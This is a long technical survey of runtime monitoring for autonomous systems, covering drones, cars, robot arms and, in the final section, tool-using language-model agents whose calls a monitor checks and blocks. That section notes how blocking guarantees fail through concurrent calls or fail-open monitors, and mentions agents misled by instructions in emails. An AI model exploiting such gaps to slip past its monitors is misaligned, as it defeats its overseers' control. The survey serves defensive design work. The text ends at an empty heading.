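An alarm raised when a drone breaks a rule usually comes too late to prevent the violation. Suppose a drone flies straight at a no-fly zone at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so once it is closer than that, it can no longer stop before entering the zone. A useful monitor has to raise the alarm before that point, with enough time left for the system to respond.

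One solution is to combine the trace with a model of what the system can do. A monitor that includes the drone's braking distance can rule out continuations in which the drone stops instantly, so it can reach a verdict before the drone arrives at the boundary. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a monitor that reads only the current battery charge may give its warning when the drone is already too far from base, while one that also predicts consumption can warn in time for the drone to return. These earlier warnings depend on the model's accuracy, so if headwinds drain the battery faster than predicted, the warning may still come too late.

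The monitor's computing time adds to the delay. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres while a monitor takes 20 milliseconds to produce a verdict. That is usually manageable, but if the monitor took a second, the drone would travel 10 metres in that time.

### Faults that leave no sign

Some faults are impossible to detect from the available observations. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) illustrate this with simple systems that normally produce the same reading at every step and can have a hidden error. In one system, the reading changes permanently two steps after the error, so an observer can then infer that the error happened. In another, the reading stays the same after the error, so no monitor can detect it.

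Detection can also be certain but arbitrarily late. In another of Bollig's systems, the reading always changes at some point after an error, but the delay has no limit, so engineers could not rely on a monitor to detect the error before the system caused harm.

A missing reading can be evidence of an error. Bollig includes a system in which the usual reading disappears for one step when the error occurs, so an observer who counts the steps can detect the error from the gap. But if an unreliable radio link can also make readings go missing, a gap no longer proves that the error occurred.

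Engineers who have a model of the system can work out before release which faults its sensors could detect. They might find that a cracked propeller mount doesn't change the readings from the drone's existing sensors, and add a vibration sensor. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds a verdict of "undefined" for cases where no further observation could show whether the system had kept or broken the rule. For the propeller mount, this would be more helpful than "inconclusive", because the engineers would know that waiting for more data is pointless.

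### Noisy readings

More often, the readings carry some information but are unreliable. A monitor can then estimate the probability that the system will soon break a rule. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with hidden Markov models. These models describe how a system moves between states that the monitor cannot observe directly, and how likely each state is to produce each reading.

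In an invented example, a vehicle is on the runway during 2% of landings. The camera misses 10% of vehicles and reports a vehicle on 5% of empty runways. If the camera reports an empty runway, the probability that a vehicle is there is about 0.2%. If it reports a vehicle, the probability is only about 27%, because vehicles on the runway are rare, like the failing motors in the earlier alarm example. A hidden Markov model repeats this kind of calculation with each new reading and also accounts for how vehicles move.

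Engineers rarely know such probabilities exactly. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn a range for each one from simulated runs, and the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with all the ranges. If vehicles were on the runway during anywhere from 1% to 10% of landings, this monitor would calculate the risk after a report of an empty runway as 1.2% rather than 0.2%.

The researchers tested the method on simulations of an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic, and of one robot observing another. In one of the robot tests, monitors that learned single probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half the traces, compared with the best estimate possible from the readings, while monitors that used ranges almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small, but they became large in a test designed to include very rare situations. A cautious monitor is most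 valuable in these situations because the training data contain so few examples of them.

The extra caution takes more computing time. On a robot model with 2,161 states, each estimate took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for single probabilities, although the researchers had not tried to make it faster. Larger models were a more serious problem. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the best possible, and learning on one with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. A real airport has many more possible states.

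The method also requires engineers to identify the right states in advance. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of this information in a simulated game of snakes and ladders, even the cautious monitor underestimated some risks. In an open environment, an engineer may well leave out a state that matters. The simulator could omit the same state, in which case more simulated runs would not reveal the gap.

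### Rules about what a camera detects

Rules about distance and speed need numbers, but many important rules concern things that only a trained perception component can detect, such as whether a gripper is holding an object. Engineers usually train a separate detector for each concept. Kapoor and colleagues argue that these detectors are often fragile and expensive, and that rules about new concepts may require new ones.

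Embedding temporal logic is a proposed method that applies temporal rules to the output of a general image model. The model converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to have nearby embeddings. To define "the gripper is empty", an engineer supplies some reference images of an empty gripper. The statement is true whenever the current image's embedding is within a set distance of a reference image's embedding. The engineer can then write "the gripper is always empty" and calculate its robustness as before.

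In one example, four successive images were at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the nearest reference image. With a limit of 0.409, the first three count as empty, and the fourth exceeds the limit by about 0.02, which breaks the rule. The gripper had closed on the object in that fourth frame.

Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated trips by a small vehicle, where they could check its output against the vehicle's true position. For rules about reaching and avoiding places, the monitor was correct at over 96% of steps. This figure is less impressive if the events are rare. The monitor detected 83% of the steps at which the vehicle had reached its goal, and 87% of its goal detections were correct. If the vehicle were at its goal during one step in ten, these rates would make the monitor correct at 97% of steps.

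The researchers also set the limit to miss fewer events, which raised the share of goal steps that the monitor detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. They chose this limit with a statistical method that guarantees a minimum detection rate only if the examples used to set the limit come from the same distribution as those encountered in use, which cannot be assumed in an open environment.

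On simulated robot arms, the method's average F1 score, which combines these two shares into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.817. The best alternative scored 0.790. The method's scores ranged from 0.593 for sorting blocks to 0.961 for picking up and placing an object. On five recordings of real robots, the method scored 0.813 and put the task's stages in the right order in four. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, scored only 0.390, but it was a small model from 2024 and a weak baseline for 2026.

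These results are promising for rules that engineers previously had to build a special detector to monitor. But a monitor that misses 7% of dangerous steps could miss a brief danger entirely, so it is still far from reliable enough for a safety rule. The embeddings are also hard to interpret. A supervisor can check whether a drone is 2 metres from a cable, but she would not know what a distance of 0.427 between embeddings means.

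### Drafting specifications with language models

Most requirements begin as ordinary prose, and translating them into formulas takes time and skill. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes work by Cohen and Peled in which a language model turned plain English into monitors through repeated prompting and checking. Ferrando proposes that language models could also predict what a system will do next, so that a monitor can warn earlier. For example, a model trained on driving logs might predict that a car near a pedestrian crossing is about to brake. If such predictions proved unreliable, the monitor would ignore them and use only the observed trace.

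Ferrando presents this as a research programme and gives no test results of his own. He warns that language models make errors, so engineers need to check the models' formulas, and that consulting a model during operation may take too long for a car or a surgical robot. Using the models to draft rules before release avoids this delay, but their errors can be subtle.

A language model, or a hurried engineer, might translate the instruction "do not take off until the garden is clear" as ¬takeoff U clear. This formula has the same form as the earlier rule about the self-test, but it would be dangerous here. As soon as the garden is clear for a moment, the verdict becomes permanently true, so the monitor will not raise an alarm if the drone takes off after a child walks under it. The correct formula is G(takeoff → clear), which requires the garden to be clear whenever the drone takes off.

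Both formulas are valid and free of contradictions, so a program that checks only for those qualities would accept either. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that a generated specification can be consistent and still fail to capture what people intended. They recommend treating a language model's output as a proposal and checking it independently. Here, an engineer could run both monitors on the trace "clear, not clear, take off", and only the correct one would report a violation.

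Zheng and colleagues also describe TARGET, a tool that uses a language model to translate traffic regulations into a restricted language. Other software checks the result and turns it into simulated driving scenarios. Engineers can trace each test back to the regulation it came from, which makes a mistranslation easier to find. But a person still has to compare the formal rule with the regulation's purpose, because that purpose isn't stated precisely enough for a program to check.

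### Does a satisfied monitor mean that the system is safe?

When a monitor reports no violation, it shows only that the recorded behaviour has not broken the written rule so far. To conclude that the system behaved safely, an engineer must also show that the rule covers everything that matters for safety and that the record matches what happened.

A drone could obey its rules about no-fly zones and cables and still drop a parcel through a greenhouse roof. Engineers can add a rule about greenhouses, but they cannot list every such hazard in advance. Missing rules are also hard to find. Developers could examine PyMOP's reports and reject 12 of them, but a harmful action that breaks no written rule produces no report.

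Rules can describe outcomes rather than situations. "Stay more than 2 metres from every object" covers trees, cables, kites and anything else in a garden, so engineers don't need to foresee how they will be arranged. A few broad rules of this kind probably prevent more harm than many narrow ones, but they also depend more heavily on perception, since the drone has to detect every object for the monitor to check the rule correctly.

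Suppose a drone's camera misses a cable half a metre away, and the nearest object it does detect is a tree at 6 metres. A monitor that uses the same camera will report a robustness of 4 metres. The rule about slowing near cables will also appear satisfied, because the drone has detected no cable. If a supervisor's screen displayed the 4-metre margin, it could raise her trust in the drone just before a crash.

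Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report their uncertainty and return "unknown" when they cannot interpret a scene, so that later checks do not treat a guess as a fact. This would help when fog blurs the image, but not when the image is sharp and the software misses the cable while reporting high confidence.

Giving the monitor its own sensor is a better safeguard against confident mistakes. In an invented example, the drone's camera misses 5% of cables, and a laser scanner used only by the monitor misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of cables. But thin cables may be hard for both to detect, just as separate programming teams may make mistakes on the same hard cases. In the worst case, the scanner would miss every cable the camera missed, and 5% of cables would still go undetected. Engineers need to measure how often both sensors miss the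 same cable, because they can't work this out from the separate error rates alone.

The same distinction applies to the school bus violations. If the cars detected the extended stop arms but their planning software did not respond to them, a monitor would have reported all 1,000 violations. If the cameras failed to detect the arms, a monitor that relied on those cameras would have stayed in "free" and reported none. Footage from cameras on the buses would show the violations in either case.

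## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and falling back to safe behaviour

A safety proof about a drone, as the previous section noted, depends on assumptions about its surroundings. It has a conditional form: if the assumptions hold, the system is safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes this as

A → [α*]S.

A stands for the assumptions, α for one cycle of control and motion, the star for any number of repetitions, and S for the safety condition. If A is true at the start, S is true after every possible run of the model. If A is false at the start, the formula implies nothing about safety. The formula also describes a mathematical model, so a proof covers the real machine only as far as the model is adequate, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out.

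Most monitors in the previous section check a system's behaviour against written rules. An assumption monitor instead checks whether the system is still in conditions where its safety proof applies.

### Which assumptions matter

*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, uses the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The safety proof assumes that the vehicle responds to commands roughly as the model predicts, that its sonar measures distances within some error, and that it neither misses obstacles nor detects ones that aren't there. A strong current could violate the first assumption, and murky water could violate the others.

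A broken assumption doesn't always put the vehicle in danger. While the vehicle's sonar is detecting an obstacle, the assumption that it never misses one is irrelevant, and when it has detected nothing, the accuracy of its distance measurements doesn't matter. A monitor that required every assumption to hold at all times would raise needless alarms, so Ruchkin and colleagues work out in advance which assumptions matter in each situation.

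If the relevant assumptions hold with probability 90%, the vehicle is safe with probability at least 90%, because it may also be safe when they don't hold. This reasoning requires a complete list of assumptions, which is hard to write for an open environment.

### Checking conditions, motion and inputs

The simplest assumption monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the operational design domain. For the drone whose proof assumed wind below 12 metres per second, it would raise an alarm when the wind reached that speed. A supervisor can easily interpret the alarm, but the monitor covers only conditions that somebody listed and that the drone can measure.

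ModelPlex, a method for deriving monitors from safety proofs, compares the machine's measured motion with the verified model. Suppose the model of a car allows its speed to fall by 0.45 to 0.55 metres per second in a tenth of a second of full braking. On ice, the speed falls by only 0.2. The model cannot produce that measurement, so the proof no longer applies. This check needs no ice sensor and works even if the designers never considered ice. Spilled oil or worn brakes would produce the same mismatch.

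ModelPlex derives its checks automatically and proves them correct. It also checks the controller's decisions, even if an untrusted program made them. But on an icy road, the monitor can detect the ice only once the car has started to brake, which may be too late to stop. Engineers also have to widen the permitted range to allow for measurement error, so the monitor will miss small departures from the model.

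Detectors of unfamiliar inputs look for data unlike the training data. One approach turns each camera image into an embedding, the list of numbers described earlier, and raises an alarm if the nearest training image is too far away. Such a detector can flag a scene that nobody listed. However, the software doesn't necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that it isn't clear how far an unusual image of a stop sign undermines a guarantee against collisions. A car may correctly read a sign covered in stickers but miss a thin cable in an ordinary scene. Engineers should therefore judge a detector by how well it predicts failures rather than how well it recognises novelty.

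### Combining several monitors

A system with several assumption monitors needs to combine their outputs into one figure. In the 2022 paper, each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and a composition rule merges the estimates. The natural rule for independent assumptions is to multiply, so if two assumptions each hold with probability 90%, both hold with probability 81%. Averaging works badly because it gives 50% when one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly doesn't, although the chance that both hold is zero.

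Ruchkin and colleagues measure calibration in much the same sense as calibrated trust. When a monitor reports an 80% probability that an assumption holds, it should hold in 80% of such cases. They measure the average gap between reported and true probabilities, and separately the largest overestimate, because overconfidence is the dangerous error.

The bound on overestimates is loose. Suppose two monitors each estimate the probability that an assumption holds, and neither is ever wrong by more than five percentage points. If the product of their estimates is 95%, the bound guarantees a probability of at least 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, that both assumptions hold. If the product is 55%, it guarantees only 0.50 × 0.50, or 25%, which allows a low combined figure to be much too optimistic.

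A second bound limits how far the combined figure can be, on average, from the true probability of safety. It is the sum of three terms: the chance that behaviour outside the model is safe anyway, the chance that behaviour outside the assumptions is safe anyway, and the average error of the combined monitor. If these were, for illustration, 5, 10 and 8 percentage points, the average difference would be at most 23 points. The first two terms make the monitor too pessimistic. Only the third can make it overestimate safety, because the system is at least as likely to be safe as its assumptions are to hold.

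These bounds treat the assumptions as independent once the combined figure is known. The position paper acknowledges that murky water can break several at once. In that case the product of their probabilities is too low and causes unnecessary alarms. If one assumption tends to fail when the other holds, the product is too high. For two assumptions that each hold 70% of the time, the product is 49%, but the true probability that both hold could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

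The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that had to build up speed to climb a hill, and on an underwater vehicle. For the car, multiplying the outputs of two monitors predicted safety with an average error of 13 percentage points, compared with 24 and 29 for the monitors alone. For the underwater vehicle, the average error was 10.7 points, only slightly below the 11.1 of the better single monitor. In both cases, the product overestimated safety by up to about 18 points.

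Training the monitors to be more cautious removed the overestimates for the underwater vehicle, but it raised the average error from 11 points to 31. The same training barely reduced the car's worst overestimate. A vehicle could reasonably slow down in response to a combined figure like this, but the figure is too inaccurate to show a supervisor as "the probability that this mission is safe".

### Conformal prediction

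Conformal prediction puts error bounds around a prediction without any knowledge of how the predictor works. Suppose a delivery drone predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. Engineers compare 99 such predictions with the pedestrians' actual positions. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the drone can draw a circle of that radius around its next prediction, and the pedestrian will be inside it with probability at least 90%.

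The guarantee requires the old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It also applies only to the average over all conditions. If one prediction in ten concerns a crowd, the circles could contain the pedestrian 98% of the time on quiet streets and only 18% of the time in crowds, and the overall figure would still be 90%. A supervisor who knew only that figure would not know how often the circles fail in crowds, just as one who knew only her drone's average reliability would not know its reliability in fog.

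A distribution shift breaks the guarantee. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that safety guarantees for a planner based on this method "collapse" when the surroundings differ from those in training. A system can also cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when machines interact, changing their safety margins changes how they act, which can change the errors that the margins have to cover. For example, if a drone starts flying closer to pedestrians, they may move differently.

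Wider bounds can compensate for a limited shift. If new conditions change the probability of any event by at most five percentage points, an engineer who wants 90% coverage can calibrate for 95%. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a related method that widens the bounds and then calculates the lowest robustness of a safety rule within them. A negative value triggers a safety override before the system breaks the rule.

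However, to decide how much to widen the bounds, an engineer must assume a limit on how far conditions can shift, and in an open environment she often has no basis for choosing one. Wider bounds also leave the drone less room to move. If it has to treat the whole width of a pavement as occupied, it may be unable to deliver anything.

### Evidence that accumulates during operation

A monitor can collect evidence that a shift has happened, rather than limiting the shift in advance. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for continuous checking because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on 100 independent days, has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

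Anytime-valid monitoring limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, explain it as betting. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and repeatedly bets against the assumption being monitored. Each bet must be fair, meaning that the score is not expected to grow while the assumption holds.

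Ville's inequality then limits how often the score gets large:

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the alarm sounds at 20. If a bettor who starts with 1 had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, she could stop there and expect to finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. Fair bets can't raise her expected wealth above her starting stake, so her chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%.

In the paper's example, a simulated agent moves left or right along a line, and the model assumes that each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. For moves to the right, a bet multiplies the score by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even at 85%, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the score isn't expected to grow if the model is right. Then a wind starts blowing to the right and raises the success rate of those moves to 95%. The score now tends to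 grow, typically reaching 20 after about 67 moves to the right.

The choice of bet can determine whether the monitor detects a mismatch. The same wind cuts the success rate of leftward moves to 55%. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, its overall success rate is (95 + 55)/2 = 75%, exactly what the model predicts without wind. A monitor that ignored direction would never accumulate evidence against the model, even though the model would be wrong about the success rate in each direction. Kurečka and colleagues therefore let the monitor use features such as direction or position. In tests on 925 monitoring problems, their method detected mismatches sooner than existing monitors did.

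### When the statistical premise fails

Ville's inequality protects against false alarms only if the bets are fair. Many monitors of this kind rank each new observation against earlier ones, and their bets are fair only when the observations are exchangeable. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested one such monitor on software that corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. At α = 5%, all 135 runs raised an alarm, compared with the roughly seven that the guarantee would permit.

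Some of these alarms may have been correct, since real weather and traffic change, but two further tests on artificial data make that an unlikely explanation for most of them. When the data were exchangeable, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm, so the monitor itself worked. In the other test the data had no drift, but the monitor read errors from software that kept adjusting itself, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. The errors were therefore not exchangeable even without drift, although the test did not show which part of the process was responsible.

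Each alarm automatically made the software adapt more aggressively, which made things worse. During one difficult episode in the weather data, this raised the error to 12 times its level without the monitor. With two of the three forecasting models, the errors grew in all six runs until the software failed completely.

Monitors can also miss real changes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, another 2026 paper, explains that when a monitor keeps adding new observations to its reference data, observations from after a shift gradually start to look normal. A drone that flew through a foggy week might stop treating fog as unusual, even though its camera still worked no better in fog. Comparing every observation with a fixed reference set avoids this, but the monitor then has to allow for errors in that set.

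### Testing a safety certificate on a robot arm

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, applied the betting method to a barrier certificate and connected the method's alarm to a protective stop. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a non-negative risk score to every state of a system. The score is at least 1 in every unsafe state and, on average, does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts with a score of 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe, again by Ville's inequality.

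When software learns B from data, the last condition may fail in places the data didn't cover, or after the surroundings change. The monitor tests it by multiplying its evidence score at each step by

1 + λ × (change in B),

where λ is the size of the bet. If B rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and λ is 5, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.2. The monitor bets more when B has been rising recently and stops betting when it has been falling. A cap on λ keeps the evidence from going below zero.

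The researchers ran a learned control policy for a robot arm on three tasks, such as opening a drawer, and introduced six faults. Some faults rotated the arm's commands so that it moved in the wrong direction, and others pushed on its hand. An alarm stopped the motors and locked the joints. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 with it. The alarm never went off in runs without a fault.

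This result used a looser setting that favours early alarms. The nominal α was 10%, but the threshold started at about 3.7 instead of 10, which raised the bound on false alarms to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19. Most of the benefit remained, but a maker who quoted the 19-run result with the 10% figure would be combining two different settings.

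In some runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Monitors that accumulate evidence are poor at catching sudden failures, which also require a direct check on distance or speed.

The alarm also doesn't measure danger directly. In one of the study's simulated systems, a disturbance invalidated the certificate, and the monitor raised alarms in 47% of runs, none of which would have become unsafe. On the robot arm, the stop reduced the number of completed runs from 12 to 10 out of 180, but the reduction was small only because the faults had already ruined most runs.

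### How many alarms are real

Unfamiliar moments are rare, as failing motors were in the earlier alarm example, so even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of these but also raises an alarm in 1% of familiar moments. In 100,000 moments, it would catch 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms would be real.

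With one check a second, that means about 36 false alarms an hour. A supervisor would soon learn to ignore them, for the reasons given earlier. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real. Requiring two alarms in a row would help less than it seems to, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so one false alarm will probably be followed by another.

With a 9% chance that conditions are unfamiliar, the system should fall back if carrying on in them would do more than about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback. Slowing down will often meet this test because it does little harm when unnecessary, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not. It therefore makes sense for the system to slow down on a weak alarm and stop on a strong one.

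### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is the standard arrangement for runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first developed it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. An untrusted controller normally runs the system, a simpler, trusted controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between them. The untrusted controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

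The monitor has to switch while the trusted controller can still recover. Consider a delivery robot moving at 10 metres per second towards a wall. If the switch takes 0.3 seconds and the brakes slow the robot by 5 metres per second squared, it needs

10 × 0.3 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 3 + 10 = 13 metres.

The monitor must therefore hand over at least 13 metres from the wall, even if the untrusted controller was about to brake by itself. If the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, the limit should be 14.

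On a wet surface where the brakes can slow the robot at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 15.5 metres to stop. If the monitor still switches at 13 metres, the robot will hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. The trusted controller works correctly, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about the brakes, so a Simplex system also needs assumption monitors like ModelPlex. Slowing down early also helps, because at 5 metres per second the robot can stop within 4 metres on the dry surface.

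Calculating the states from which a system can recover is much harder for an aircraft or a car in traffic. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a 2026 paper on choosing between several controllers, identifies this difficulty as the main limit on safe switching. If engineers overestimate the recoverable region, the monitor switches too late, and if they underestimate it, the trusted controller takes over so often that the system loses the benefit of the better controller.

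The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the untrusted controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor switched controllers at 13 metres in both directions, the robot could alternate between them around that distance, so an engineer might require 18 metres before control is returned.

Most versions of Simplex protect against bad control decisions but not against bad perception. If both controllers rely on a camera that has missed a wall, the monitor won't switch controllers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) belongs to a line of work that runs a simpler, verifiable method alongside the learned perception software. As with the separate laser scanner in the previous section, the benefit depends on how often both methods miss the same object.

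### Shielding and aircraft practice

Shielding intervenes in individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. A shield checks each proposed action against a safety rule and blocks or corrects it if necessary (*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, 2026). For example, a shield could block only the movements that would leave a delivery drone unable to stop before a no-fly zone. The drone's learned controller would keep control of everything else, including the delivery.

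The shield needs a model of what each action will do to determine which actions are safe. Cao and colleagues note that established shielding methods assume such a model is known before deployment. That assumption suits a factory robot better than a drone in an unfamiliar garden, where a shield with the wrong model might block safe movements and permit dangerous ones.

ASTM, an international standards body, has published a standard practice for runtime assurance in aviation. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft and was meant to help applicants show the aviation authority that a system containing complex functions would stay within safe limits. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to aircraft systems generally and presents runtime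 assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that engineers cannot fully verify.

This makes certification more practical, because the maker can concentrate the most rigorous work on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. ASTM requires those components to meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets for them. The practice also includes requirements for determining the safe boundaries, where an error would do the most damage. Even a perfectly built monitor would fail on the wet surface if its boundary were set at 13 metres.

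### Is there a safe fallback?

All these arrangements assume that the system has a safe action available. A robot arm in a workshop can lock its joints, although even that could trap somebody's hand. Vehicles have fewer good options. A drone with a failing motor cannot stop in the air, and it may be above a busy road.

A car can stop, but a stationary car is a hazard to others. Suppose it stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, and the driver behind is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, she needs about 109 metres to stop. If she can see only 80 metres ahead, she will hit it. Both of the fatal crashes described earlier, of Ford cars in hands-free mode, involved stationary vehicles.

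Pulling over is often better than stopping in place, but it requires the car to detect its surroundings correctly just after something has gone wrong. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over while she was still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and injured her further. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

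Clearing the lane is a reasonable response to many minor crashes, but the Cruise car should have stayed still. Its fallback failed because the car had misjudged what had happened. A rule to stay put after every collision would have avoided this injury, but it would leave some cars and passengers exposed to fast traffic. Staying put is the better default when the car cannot rule out a person underneath it, since moving could turn a survivable injury into a fatal one.

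Another possible fallback is to return control to a person. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car covers roughly 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. The drivers were free to take their time, so the longest times don't show how slowly they would react to danger.

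Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are ready to drive well. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control. In both experiments, participants drove in simulators and knew that a handover would come. A driver who has watched a car work well for months may be less ready, and a remote supervisor of forty drones first has to work out which one needs intervention and why.

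To allow for the slowest drivers, a monitor would therefore have to detect trouble half a minute or more in advance. That is feasible when a car is approaching the end of its mapped area or a forecast storm, but not when a pedestrian falls into the road. Even when a person is available to take over, the machine needs its own fallback until she is ready and in case she doesn't respond.

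## Runtime checks on software agents that act through tools

Holding back an action is a safe fallback for software agents more often than for vehicles. A driver may need half a minute to take over a car properly, and the car keeps moving during that time, whereas an agent about to refund a customer can usually wait. Holding back is not always safe, though. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight and a monitor then stops it from booking the new one, the passenger is left without a flight.

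### From model output to action

A language model only produces text. Developers make an agent by putting the model in a loop with tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". A program sends the model instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes either a reply or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details, such as refund(Ana, £40). The program runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model writes a reply.

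Each run leaves a trace of messages, tool calls and results. A monitor can check the calls without a specification for the model's internal reasoning, which nobody knows how to write. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, with monitors that read only the trace. A rule about refunds applies the same way whether the model misread the policy, made a slip or followed a misleading instruction in an email.

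Monitoring an agent's tool calls is in one respect easier than monitoring a drone. A drone's monitor may miss a cable because the camera missed it, whereas a tool call specifies exactly which action the agent proposes. A monitor can easily detect that an agent is sending an email, but harm in the wording, such as dangerous advice, is harder to detect.

### Stopping a call before it runs

A monitor can prevent an action only if it checks the tool call after the model writes it and before the program runs it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints that hold a call until the monitor responds from those that only report it. A monitor that checks a refund after the program issues it can alert someone or start a repair, but it can't stop the payment.

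Ferrando proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every action that has an effect passes through a checkpoint.
- The system checks and runs actions one at a time.
- The monitor rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, stops the call.

Each condition can fail in practice. If an agent requests two refunds for the same order at once, the monitor may check both before either has gone through, find no earlier refund and allow both. Designers may also choose to let calls run when the monitor breaks down, as Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) did for their checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*. This avoids blocking calls needlessly but gives up the guarantee.

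A monitor that blocks actions also has to distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. The school bus monitor described earlier stays in "violated" once the car has passed a bus. If a refund monitor worked that way, one blocked attempt would make it reject every later refund, including valid ones. Ferrando's solution is to judge each new request against completed actions and keep the blocked attempt in a separate audit record.

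### A refund rule from plain words to enforcement

Suppose a shop's policy says "no refund before the customer's identity is confirmed". The event that triggers the check is a proposed refund to some customer c. The condition is that the agent has already confirmed c's identity, so the monitor needs a list of the customers confirmed so far. In temporal logic, with O meaning "at some earlier step", the rule for every customer c is

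G(refund(c) → O confirmed(c)).

This rule concerns only the past, so the monitor can always return a definite verdict when the agent proposes a refund. For a rule about what must happen later, it might have to return "inconclusive".

An engineer still has to decide what counts as confirmation. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval. The monitor should therefore add a customer to its list only when the identity-checking tool returns a success. It must also keep customers separate, as in this invented trace:

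| Step | Proposed call | Confirmed before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up Ana's order | Nobody | Run |
| 2 | Refund Ana £40 | Nobody | Block |
| 3 | Check Ana's identity (succeeds) | Nobody | Run |
| 4 | Refund Ana £40 | Ana | Run |
| 5 | Refund Ben £40 | Ana | Block |

The shop may want confirmations to expire. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a similar rule that allows an agent to export data only within 24 hours of the owner's consent. Their monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one after 48 hours.

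The last choice is how the monitor should respond at step 2. If it refuses the refund, it should at least return the reason so the agent can identify what went wrong. It could also replace the refund with a call to the identity tool, though that call needs its own check. Asking a person makes more sense when the rule can't settle the case, for instance when a customer has lost the phone she uses to prove her identity. Users approve almost every request when an agent asks constantly, so the shop should save human review for cases like this.

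### Comparing the main approaches

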